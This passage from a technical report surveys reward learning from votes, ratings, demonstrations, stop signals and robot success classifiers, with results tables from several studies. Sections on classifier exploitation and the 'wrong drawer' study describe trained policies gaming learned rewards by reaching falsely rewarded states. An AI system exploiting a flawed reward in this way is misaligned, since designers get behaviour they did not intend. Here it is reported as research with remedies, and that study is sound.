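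More votes would not correct this. Xing proves that if the defaults are unknown, any set of rewards can fit the votes, given suitable values of η. Even when the defaults are zero and β is known, the number of votes needed to tell which of two options is better grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes. Giving raters more time, or tools that help them find the flaw, may be cheaper.

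There is suggestive evidence that this happens in practice. Xing examined 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena and looked for cycles, where the strengths of preference between models do not fit any single set of scores. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce. A single score per model cannot explain the excess, but the loss from using one was tiny, and the excess became weaker when ties counted as half a win. The cycles could also have arisen because different people asked the models different questions.

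Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between people. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so they contained information about the size of the gap that a single vote did not. Xing suggests that annotation companies record these times, which could help separate near-ties from clear differences. However, nothing in the bar experiment was hidden, and someone who misses a hidden flaw may also answer quickly.

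### Learning the behaviour model from known rewards

A designer who doubts every behaviour model can try to learn the link between behaviour and reward from examples. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do this in *Supervised Reward Inference*, using behaviour from many tasks with known rewards. One neural network turns a set of demonstrations into a summary of the task, and another uses this summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted and known rewards. The system can then infer the reward for a new task from behaviour alone, without any planning.

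The method does not assume that the person was trying to earn a high return, so it can learn from a pointing gesture, or from someone who always reaches for the wrong place in the same way. With enough data, its prediction approaches the average reward implied by the behaviour, which is the best any method can do. The proof requires that the network can represent that prediction and that the training examples come from the same distribution as the new behaviour.

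Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or move an object to one. In the table, 1 means the hand or object was at the goal throughout, and 0 means it was on average no closer than at the start. The imitation methods are behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL, which all assume more or less competent demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Task | Supervised reward inference | Best imitation method | Training on the true reward |
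| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gestures towards the goal | Move an object | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Circles around a wrong position | Reach a point | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0.96 |
| Circles around a wrong position | Move an object | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

These results used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. Reaching needed far less data, scoring 0.79 with 80 tasks and 1,000 labelled states each, but moving an object scored only 0.27 with that amount. When the labelled states left out places the robot might later visit, the network sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit.

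The published version, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2026), adds a near-perfect result on an earlier benchmark for learning from flawed behaviour. In the robot experiments, however, the demonstrators were programs whose errors followed a fixed rule. People's errors are less regular, and someone who gestures differently from the people in the training data could mislead the system.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. The method avoids this problem by also using direct information about rewards. A program can supply this information in a simulation, but for most human goals Schwarzer and colleagues expect to need people to label goals, rewards or preferences, or some other way of estimating them. Labelling the training tasks could still be worthwhile if the system then handles many new tasks from behaviour alone.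 But the system will also copy any systematic error in the labels. For example, if the camera hid spills from the people labelling the training tasks, the network will learn to infer that the owners didn't mind spills.

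## Which source teaches most for the same effort, and does mixing them help?

A designer with a fixed budget needs to know how much effort each source takes and what it could reveal. The table compares the effort needed to get one item of evidence from each source. It also includes stop signals, in which a supervisor watches the system work and halts it when things go badly.

| Source | What takes the time | Skill and equipment | What limits the volume |
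| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success label or rating | Watching one attempt | Enough knowledge to judge the result, and a recording | Paid hours |
| Comparison | Watching two attempts | As for ratings | Paid hours |
| Verifier result | Writing the test once | Programming, and a task that a program can check | Computing power and the supply of checkable tasks |
| Volunteered label | One click | None | How many users respond |
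| Stop signal | Watching until something goes wrong | A supervisor and a stop button | Supervised running time |
| Demonstration | Doing the task | The ability to do it, and a way to record it or steer the robot | Skilled people and equipment |
| Logged behaviour | Nothing extra | A system that people already use | The number of users |

The time per item depends on the material. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) allowed 3 seconds for comparing two states of a simulated robot, a lower bound taken from Christiano and colleagues. Comparing two long research reports takes far longer. Asking for a dollar amount as well as a choice, as Whitfill and Slocum did, added an estimated 6 to 10% to the time.

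### How much one answer can tell

A success label or a comparison answers a yes-or-no question, so it carries at most 1 bit of information, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A five-point rating carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Real answers usually carry less. If 95% of a robot's attempts fail, a success label carries 0.29 bits on average, because the labeller nearly always gives the same answer.

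These ceilings imply a minimum amount of work for a full ranking. There are 1,000! ways to order 1,000 attempts, and log₂(1,000!) is about 8,530, so sorting them takes at least about 8,530 error-free comparisons. At 3 seconds each, that is about seven hours. Rating every attempt on a five-point scale takes only 1,000 judgements, but it leaves five groups of ties. If the groups are equal in size, sorting within them takes at least about 6,230 more comparisons.

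Errors increase the number of comparisons needed. If 20% of answers are flipped at random, each comparison provides at most 0.28 bits of information, so sorting the 1,000 attempts takes at least 30,700 comparisons.

A demonstration can carry much more information than a direct label. With ten possible actions at each of 50 steps, it picks out one of 10⁵⁰ trajectories, which is up to 166 bits. Most of this information has nothing to do with the reward. For example, it may include which foot the coffee robot's owner put forward first.

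What the designer wants is information about the reward function. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for it, which amounts to

information gained = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known)

Suppose again that a slow cup is worth 1 to the owner, and that a fast cup is equally likely to be worth 3 or 1.5. The robot's uncertainty about which cup the owner will choose is 0.81 bits. Even if the robot knew the reward function, 0.74 bits would remain, because the owner's choices are noisy. The comparison therefore yields only 0.07 bits about the reward. Asking the owner to choose between a fast cup and a spill would yield half as much, since the owner will probably pick the fast cup whether that cup is worth 3 or 1.5.

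### Judging many things at once

Zhang and colleagues tried to collect more feedback per minute by letting people judge whole groups of states. Their program draws a map on which similar states lie close together. The user hovers over points to see the states, draws a loop around each group of states that seem about equally good, and ranks the groups. The program turns the ranking into comparisons between individual states, so five groups of 20 states each give 4,000 comparisons.

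The 4,000 comparisons provide less information than 4,000 separate answers would, because many of them are nearly identical. Sorting 100 states into five ranked groups of 20 provides at most 219 bits, which is still a lot for one short session.

In simulation, the method took 1,330 seconds of human time to teach a robot arm to reach a point, while one-at-a-time comparisons took 3,345 seconds, about 2.5 times as long. Teaching a two-legged "cheetah" to stand on its head took 1,800 seconds with the method and 12,489 with the comparisons, about 7 times as long. The comparisons had the advantage of a simulated labeller that made no mistakes, but they were between single states, and clips might have given the labeller more information.

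### When a score beats a comparison

Zhang and colleagues asked for rankings because people's numerical ratings are noisy. That is a good reason only if the ratings are noisy enough, and we can use the models from earlier sections to calculate the noise level at which rankings and ratings teach equally well.

Suppose a rater sees two cups of coffee whose returns differ by Δ. The rater can either pick the better cup or score both. If n raters pick, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1, the variance of the estimated gap is about

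1 / (n p(1 − p))

where p = σ(Δ) is the chance of picking the better cup. If n raters instead score both cups, and each score has an independent error with standard deviation s, the variance is 2s²/n. Scoring is therefore more precise when

s² < 1 / (2p(1 − p))

For two cups of nearly equal value, p is close to a half and scoring is better if s is below 1.41. For the slow and fast cups, which differ by 2, scoring is better if s is below 2.18. Comparisons work best when the options are close, because when one is clearly better, nearly everyone picks it and the votes give little information about the size of the gap.

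In the standard derivation of Bradley–Terry, the noise in the rater's impression of each option has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which suggests using that value for s. A rater who could report those impressions as numbers would always give more information than one who only picks between the options. Estimating the gap between the slow and fast cups to within half a point, with 95% confidence, would take about 51 pairs of scores or 146 votes.

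Comparisons work better than scores when asking for a number adds its own error. Suppose a different person scores each cup, and some people are more generous than others. For two nearly equal cups, comparisons become the better choice once the standard deviation of generosity reaches 0.6, which is a fifth of the distance between a spill and a fast cup. For the slow and fast cups, it has to reach about 1.8. This error cancels out if the same person scores both cups. A designer can therefore choose between scores and comparisons by running a small pilot to measure how much raters' scales differ.

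### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested which question a robot should ask next when it can request either a demonstration or a comparison. They used eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells, in which the reward was a weighted sum of each cell's red, green and blue values. The robot could ask about four of the worlds and was tested on the other four. Before each of ten questions, it estimated how many candidate reward functions would remain after each possible demonstration or comparison, and requested the one that would leave the fewest. A simulated person answered without mistakes. The results are averages over 50 true reward functions.

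Demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later, as one would expect from Larian and colleagues' theorems. After a few demonstrations, the reward functions that still fit the data mostly have the same best route, so further demonstrations add little. A robot that could use both ended with less regret (the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one) than a robot limited to demonstrations. It also reached that level of regret in fewer questions than a robot limited to comparisons.

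However, the experiment assumed that every question took the same effort. If a demonstration takes as much effort as 50 comparisons, the robot should switch to comparisons much earlier, or never ask for a demonstration at all. Jeon and colleagues note that effort is easy to add to their formula. The selection rule also slightly favored demonstrations, because it scored comparisons by their worst possible answer and demonstrations by their average one.

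### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Most studies compare only two or three sources. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six, all simulated from known reward functions. It tested them on six simulated bodies that had to move (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid), a robot arm that had to sweep an object into place, and three driving tasks.

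The simulated person's answers came from the true reward and from expert policies trained on it:

- **Ratings** placed the return of a 50-step clip on a scale from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons** picked the clip with the higher return, leaving out pairs that were nearly equal.
- **Demonstrations** showed what the best expert policy would do. The reward model learned to prefer them to random behaviour.
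- **Corrections** paired a clip with a better one by an expert that started from the same state.
- **Descriptions** gave the average reward for a group of similar states and actions.
- **Descriptive comparisons** said which of two such groups was better.

Each reward model learned from about 10,000 items, and a new agent then trained on its predictions. Without noise, descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Comparisons, the usual choice in practice, did no better than several other types. In three environments, agents trained with some feedback types matched the expert policies. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than with the true reward.

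Metz and colleagues then added noise at levels from 0.1 to 3. At a level of 0.5, the error in a rating has a standard deviation of 5 points before the program limits the rating to the ends of the scale. In comparisons, the noise mostly flips close pairs, and in demonstrations, it distorts the recorded states and actions. Descriptions were the most robust. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward, while those learned from demonstrations had a low correlation to begin with and changed less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from fitting tiny differences too closely.

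With fewer items, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. But the test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because their rating bins and groups still came from the full dataset.

The success of descriptions is weak evidence about what a designer should ask people for. A rating compresses 50 steps into one number from 1 to 10, while a description gives the average of the true rewards in one small region, and 10,000 descriptions cover the whole dataset. To provide them, a person would have to understand what each region contains and know its reward, which is close to writing the reward function by hand. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect.

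Their results also show that a reward model's correlation with the true reward can be a poor guide to how well an agent will do. In Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated weakly with the true one, while in Ant, agents performed only moderately well despite a high correlation. A demonstration-based reward that only separates skilled from random movement can be enough to teach walking, even if it assigns the wrong value to most steps.

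### Why a second source can help

Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources complement each other when each can rule out mistakes that the other cannot. In the coffee example, the owner's decision to dash does not show whether the owner likes fast coffee or spills. Ranking the fast cup first and the spill last settles that, but only the decision to dash shows whether fast coffee is worth the risk of a spill.

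If every direction of the three weights is equally likely beforehand, the decision to dash leaves half of the possibilities, the ranking leaves a sixth, and the two together leave a twelfth. The ranking alone would still leave a sixth, however many times the owner repeated it.

Jeon and colleagues give a similar example with a robot arm that must trade off efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They began with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A designer wrote a reward function that worked in two training scenes, but many of the sets consistent with it produced bad movements in two new scenes, some too close to the person. The designer then improved one of the arm's movements and answered one comparison. Every set consistent with all three kinds of evidence produced the right movement in all four scenes.

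A person's choice of which type of feedback to give can also be informative. If someone switches a robot off when they could have nudged its arm, the robot's plan was probably too bad to fix with a nudge. Jeon and colleagues call this choice of feedback the meta-choice, and most methods ignore it.

Combining sources is harder in practice, because a star rating, a vote and a route are on different scales. The simplest method trains one reward model per source, rescales their outputs and averages them. Metz and colleagues did this with all six types, and also tried giving more certain models more weight. In HalfCheetah, the average matched the best single type. In Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. In a preliminary HalfCheetah experiment, pairs without corrections did better than either type alone, but adding corrections, the weakest type there, lowered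 performance because averaging does not discount an inaccurate model.

### One reward function behind four kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) trains a single reward model on all the sources at once. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean reward and a measure of its uncertainty. Each source has its own behaviour model: Bradley–Terry for comparisons, an action-level Boltzmann model for demonstrations, and an ordered logit with learned cutpoints for ratings.

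The model of stop signals is new here. At each step, the chance that the supervisor stops the robot is

1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

where the shortfall of an action is how much worse it is than the best one available, and λ is the supervisor's strictness. Old mistakes fade by a factor ρ at every step. If λ is 0.5, ρ is 0.1 and the coffee robot takes a step that costs it 2 points, the owner stops it with probability 0.63. If the owner lets it continue and the next step is a good one, the probability falls to 0.10.

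Training adds up the log-probabilities that the four models assign to the evidence, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a demonstration. A second network estimates the value of each action, which avoids solving a planning problem at every update, and a penalty keeps the two networks consistent. On the grid worlds, training took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for a standard sampling method that solves the planning problem each time.

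The tests used three small grid worlds and three classic control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The amounts of feedback were very unequal:

| Environments | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stop signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three grids | 64 | 1 | 64 | 256 |
| Acrobot and CartPole | 256 | 4 | 256 | 64 |
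| LunarLander | 256 | 32 | 256 | 256 |

The next table gives the average score over ten runs. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. Scores can exceed 100 because a learned reward is sometimes easier to train on than the true one.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stop signals | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliff grid | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
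| Sparse grid | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

No single source was best everywhere. One demonstration was more useful than 64 comparisons in the cliff and sparse grids, but much less useful in the trap grid. Using all four sources was clearly better than using any one of them in the cliff and trap grids, but clearly worse than using demonstrations alone in LunarLander. Using all four also beat averaging separate reward models, which scored 54.9 in the cliff grid, 47.3 in the trap grid and 59.9 in LunarLander.

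In these tests, the combined model learned from all the data, which in the grids meant 385 items, while the comparison-only model had 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every method had the same total of 64 items, or 256 for LunarLander. A search program tried between 125 and 200 settings for each combination, including different ways of dividing the total between sources.

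| Environment | Best single source | Best pair | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliff grid | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.8 (ratings or stop signals) | 99.8 (demonstrations and stop signals) | 99.8 |
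| CartPole | 100.0 (any) | 100.0 (any but comparisons and stop signals) | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

Most of the advantage of using all four sources disappeared. The combination did not beat the best single source by more than chance in any grid, and it was far behind in the trap grid. Much of the gain in the first test may therefore have come from having more evidence. Demonstrations and ratings won as a pair in two of the grids, so mixing sources can be worthwhile, but the same pair scored only 55.5 in the trap grid. A designer would not know in advance which pair to choose. The search avoided this problem by scoring each setting on the finished policy's true return.

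"Equal" here also means an equal number of items, so a demonstration and a stop signal each count as one, even though they would take a person very different amounts of time to provide.

In the trap grid, with equal totals, combining all four sources produced a learned reward closer to the true one than any other combination did, by a measure that ignores potential shaping and changes of scale. Yet the policy trained on that reward was one of the worst. Metz and colleagues also found that the more accurate reward function was not the more useful one.

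### What one bad demonstration can do

Baur and colleagues also spoiled the sources, using the original unequal amounts of feedback. They made the comparisons almost random, made the demonstrator almost random, added heavy noise to the ratings, and had the supervisor stop the robot much less readily than the algorithm assumed. The algorithm kept its original assumptions about how reliable each source was. These are the scores for all four sources together:

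| What the researchers spoiled | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stop signals | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

Three of the sources could be corrupted with little effect because the others compensated for them. Models that relied on a single corrupted source usually did far worse, scoring between 10 and 47. But in two of the grids, corrupting the single demonstration did about as much damage as corrupting everything, even though there were 384 other items.

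The likely reason is that the algorithm gave the demonstrations too much weight. It assumed a temperature of 0.1, at which a demonstrator is about 148 times as likely to take the best action as one worth 0.5 less. The real demonstrator had a temperature of 10 and took the two actions almost equally often. The algorithm therefore treated every aimless step as strong evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. Similarly, if the coffee robot mistook a guest looking for the bathroom for an expert making a delivery, a few votes from the owner would not be enough to correct it.

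The assumed noise levels therefore act as hidden weights on the different sources. A designer who is unsure about a demonstrator should assume a higher temperature or let the algorithm estimate it, which Baur and colleagues say their method allows. The test shows that a small amount of evidence can outweigh a large amount if the algorithm assumes that the smaller amount is less noisy than it is. It doesn't show that demonstrations are always the most dangerous source, because the four kinds of damage were not equally severe on any common scale.

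### Preferences with good and bad demonstrations

A common way to combine demonstrations with comparisons is to train on the demonstrations first and then fine-tune on the comparisons. By the second stage, the model may have forgotten what it learned in the first. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) proposes a method, LEOPARD, that uses both throughout training.

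LEOPARD turns all the evidence into statements that one trajectory is better than another. A good demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far, and a deliberately bad one ranks below it. People can also rank the demonstrations among themselves. For each trajectory τ, the model then has to explain why it beats everything ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)/T) / (exp(R(τ)/T) + Σ exp(R(τ′)/T))

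where the sum covers only the trajectories τ′ that rank below τ. If the coffee robot has so far produced a spill and a slow delivery, and the owner demonstrates a fast one, the probability is 0.84 at T = 1, as it was for the Boltzmann demonstrator. The difference is that the sum contains trajectories the robot has actually produced, so nobody has to list everything the owner could have done. As the robot improves, its new attempts join the sum. One drawback is that the method will keep ranking the demonstration above the robot's attempts even after the robot has become just as good.

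With a mix of simulated comparisons and good demonstrations, LEOPARD beat the two-stage method and an adversarial method in all four test environments. In HalfCheetah it reached a return of 5,650, while the best result from the other two methods was 1,540. Part of this lead may come from the rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use.

Brown and colleagues then varied the mixture of sources. Each mixture got a share of the full amount of each source, so a mixture of two had half as much of each. The table shows the average final return over 16 runs. For Cliff Walking, the researchers excluded up to three runs per mixture in which the agent kept falling off the cliff.

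| Evidence | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | LunarLander | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Combining comparisons with good demonstrations ranked first or second in three of the environments and third in LunarLander, though several of the gaps are within the margin of error. Bad demonstrations helped only in Cliff Walking, where an agent needs to learn about one specific disaster. In HalfCheetah and Ant, they took up budget that would have been better used on good demonstrations, because there are many ways to run badly and a few examples teach an agent little about how to run well.

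### What simulated people leave out

Nearly all the feedback in these experiments came from programs that simulated people. Because the researchers know the true reward, they can measure exactly how far a method falls short. They can also corrupt one source of feedback without changing the others. If a method fails with simulated people who behave exactly as it assumes, there is little reason to expect it to work with real people.

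But researchers set the noise levels in a simulation, so it can't show which source people are better at supplying. The point at which scores and comparisons teach equally well depends on how much error each contains, and Metz and colleagues gave all their feedback types comparable noise. They warn that their scheme may understate human error, since it rarely flips an easy comparison, while a real person can misread the question or click the wrong button. The simulated demonstrators were also trained policies, so their demonstrations didn't reflect the difficulty a person has steering a robot arm with a joystick.

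Zhang and colleagues had a real person rank groups of states in two of their three tasks. The person did about as well as the simulated labeller in one task and better in the other, where a single bad run had pulled down the simulated average. This supports their estimate of how well people can rank groups, but they did only three runs per task.

The simulations also make each source's errors independent, which methods that multiply probabilities assume. Real errors often have a common cause. If a camera doesn't show spills, a person watching through it will give spilled cups high ratings, prefer them in comparisons and never press the stop button. An algorithm that treats these three signals as independent will assign a very high probability to spills being harmless. A demonstration could reveal the mistake, because an owner who carries the cup can see spills on the carpet.

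## What have robot-learning experiments found?

In the previous section's simulations, a program could compute the true reward and restart a task instantly. With a real robot, a person or an automated system has to detect whether an attempt succeeded, put the objects back for the next attempt, and step in before the robot damages anything. These jobs can take much more human time than the judgements themselves.

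### Sensing success

Engineers have often had to build a sensor for each task. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, mention thermal cameras that track liquids and accelerometers that detect whether a door is open. Simpler measurements can fail to show whether the robot has completed the task. When the researchers rewarded a robot for moving its gripper to the right position to drape a cloth over a box, the gripper moved straight there, but the cloth didn't end up on the box.

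According to *SLOPE* (2026), researchers now usually get the success signal either from a classifier that reads camera images or from an operator who judges each attempt. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a classifier. Their system, HIL-SERL, is the base for much of the later work, and it learns a task in five steps:

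1. An operator steers the robot through roughly ten attempts, which yield about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else. This takes about five minutes.
2. A neural network learns to tell the two groups apart. It usually gets more than 95% of test images right, and the operator can collect extra images to correct its mistakes.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
4. The robot practises. The classifier checks the camera images, which the system has cropped and shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and gives a reward of 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise.
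5. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck. The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations, and half of every training batch comes from that store.

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all 12 of its individual tasks, which included inserting a memory card, assembling a car dashboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. The operator spends a few minutes on labels and demonstrations, then stands by for hours to intervene. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the amount of labour this takes and tries to automate the interventions.

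A classifier with 95% accuracy can also reward many failed attempts, because it checks for success many times during each one. At ten checks a second, it makes 100 checks in a ten-second attempt. If each check of a failed attempt had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of failed attempts would receive a reward at some point. Requiring two detections in a row would cut this to about 1%. In practice the errors are not independent, because a classifier that misjudges a camera view once will probably misjudge it again.

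### How a policy exploits the classifier

A policy earns a reward if it accidentally reaches a view that the classifier wrongly labels a success, so training makes it go there more often. Singh and colleagues explain that the policy can end up in states unlike anything in the classifier's training images, where the classifier's output is unreliable. Collecting examples of failure from every part of the state space in advance could prevent this, but it is impractical.

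One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier during practice, using the states that the current policy visits as examples of failure. If the robot finds a pose that the classifier wrongly classifies as success, that pose soon appears among the failure examples and stops producing reward. The method closely resembles AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier in this report, except that people supply pictures of the outcome instead of demonstrations.

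Once the robot starts to succeed, this procedure labels some real successes as failures. The damage is smaller than one might expect. Suppose half of each training batch consists of success images and half of recent robot states, and a share s of those robot states are real successes that look just like the images. The best output for a success is then

1/(1 + s)

which is 0.95 when s is 5% and 0.5 when the robot always succeeds. A state that never appears among the success images gets 0, so succeeding still pays better than failing. The calculation depends on balanced batches, which Liu, in *Reward Learning*, a set of course notes, also recommends. Without them, a classifier can learn to answer "failure" nearly every time.

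Singh and colleagues added a second remedy. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the recent image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and the user labels it a success or a failure. The robot asks about high-scoring images because only a state with a high score can be a false alarm. The researchers tested both remedies on a real robot arm, starting from 80 success images per task. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

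| Reward | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth | Shelve a book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions to the user | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy's states as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full method used only 25 queries for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, and the robot practised for between 90 minutes and 4 hours. The fixed classifier failed all 30 trials, which is a clear result even though each method had only ten trials per task.

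HIL-SERL performs well without updating its classifier in this way, perhaps because demonstrations and corrections keep the robot near states covered by the classifier's training data.

### When the lighting changes

A fixed classifier can also fail when the room changes. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extended HIL-SERL with a classifier that learns from the operator's confirmations during practice. Confirmed images count as successes and all others as provisional failures. The classifier's own detections never become success labels, so it cannot reinforce its false positives by training on them.

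Researchers changed the scene twice while a robot arm learned to push a piece of candy, and twice more while it learned to put away a medicine box. By the end, the original success classifier agreed with the operator's confirmations about 46% of the time on the first task and 40% on the second, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The updated classifier reached 96% and 91%. These figures measure agreement with the operator rather than accuracy, because a success that the operator forgot to confirm counts as a failure.

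Under changed lighting, the full EvoHIL system succeeded 93% of the time with the candy and 73% with the box. Without classifier updates, the rates were 70% and 47%. HIL-SERL's rates were 20% and 15%, but that comparison is less fair because EvoHIL also trained on artificially relit images. Each figure comes from a single selected policy, so another training run could give different numbers.

### Reward models for any task

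HIL-SERL needs a new classifier for every task. A more ambitious aim is a single reward model that takes a video and an instruction and scores how well the robot followed the instruction. Cabi and colleagues took an early step in 2019 with reward sketching. People watched recordings of a robot and drew a curve showing how close it was to finishing the task at each moment, and a network learned to predict the curves.

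Current systems start from vision-language models, which are large models trained on images and text. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) first compared different kinds of reward that such a model could predict. In three simulated tasks, policies learned much faster from a learned progress score of 1 to 5 than from a learned success label, probably because a score can distinguish an attempt that nearly worked from one that never started. A continuous score did no better than the five levels, which people find easier to apply consistently.

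Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created failure examples from recordings of successful attempts. They either paired a video with a different instruction or cut it short so that it showed only partial progress. They tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot episodes with human-checked scores. No model did well on every kind of task. The two models the team had trained ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones. On a real robot, training with rewards from the larger of these two worked better than using Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human rewards worked best.

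*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress scores with comparisons, neither of which required new human judgements. Its training set has more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. In a demonstration, progress rises from 0 to 1 with time, so the halfway frame gets 0.5. A failed attempt has no such obvious score, but it can still be ranked below a successful one. The team also built comparisons in which a video played forwards ranks above the same video partly rewound, and a video of the right task ranks above one of the wrong task.

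Robometer ranked attempts more accurately than earlier models, improving rank correlation by 14% on average. Robots that learned using it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative in each application. The method is hard to classify as either direct labeling or inference, because its scores look like direct labels but come from demonstrations and an assumption that the demonstrator made steady progress.

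### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from HIL-SERL's) found that such a reward model can pass the usual checks and still teach a robot to do the wrong thing. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the upper drawer rose by 11 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. RoboReward's larger model had the same problem as Robometer.

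Policies trained in simulation behaved similarly on a real arm, with 120 trials per row:

| Training reward | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Testing Robometer on the starting policy's attempts would not have shown a designer that it had trouble recognising wrong-drawer failures. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts in which little happened, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

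The optimal-policy formula behind DPO explains the result. It implies that when training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the starting policy's average. Successes had an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures therefore became more common along with successes, despite scoring slightly lower, and the remaining failures, which averaged about 0.18, became less common.

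Before training, a designer can check a reward model by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes, scoring them with the reward model, and looking for any bad outcome that scores above the attempts it could replace. This check was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In one stacking task, it correctly indicated that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, an error that rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. The check needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

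The researchers also found two repairs. The first, labelled "corrected images" in the table, requires a simulator, which put every object the instruction did not mention back in its place before Robometer scored the result. The second was a success classifier trained on outcome labels for this task, which raised success without raising wrong-drawer failures. A general reward model may therefore save a designer most of the labelling, but the designer still needs labels on the robot's own attempts to find out what the model fails to detect.

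### What demonstrations and corrections add

Most of these robots use demonstrations as experience and get their reward from success labels, rather than inferring it from the demonstrations. One reason to separate the two is that an action that works well for a person may work poorly for a robot. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) rewards reaching the right states instead of copying the operator's movements, because a neural network takes time to respond and so its best actions differ from the operator's. T-REX, a method from 2019, does infer a reward from demonstrations, using their ranking from worst to best so that a policy can aim to outperform the best one. Its tests used simulated robots and Atari games.

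HIL-SERL's experiments come closest to separating the sources on real robots. All three versions below had the same kind of success reward:

| Human help | Insert a memory card | Assemble a dashboard | Flip an object in a pan |
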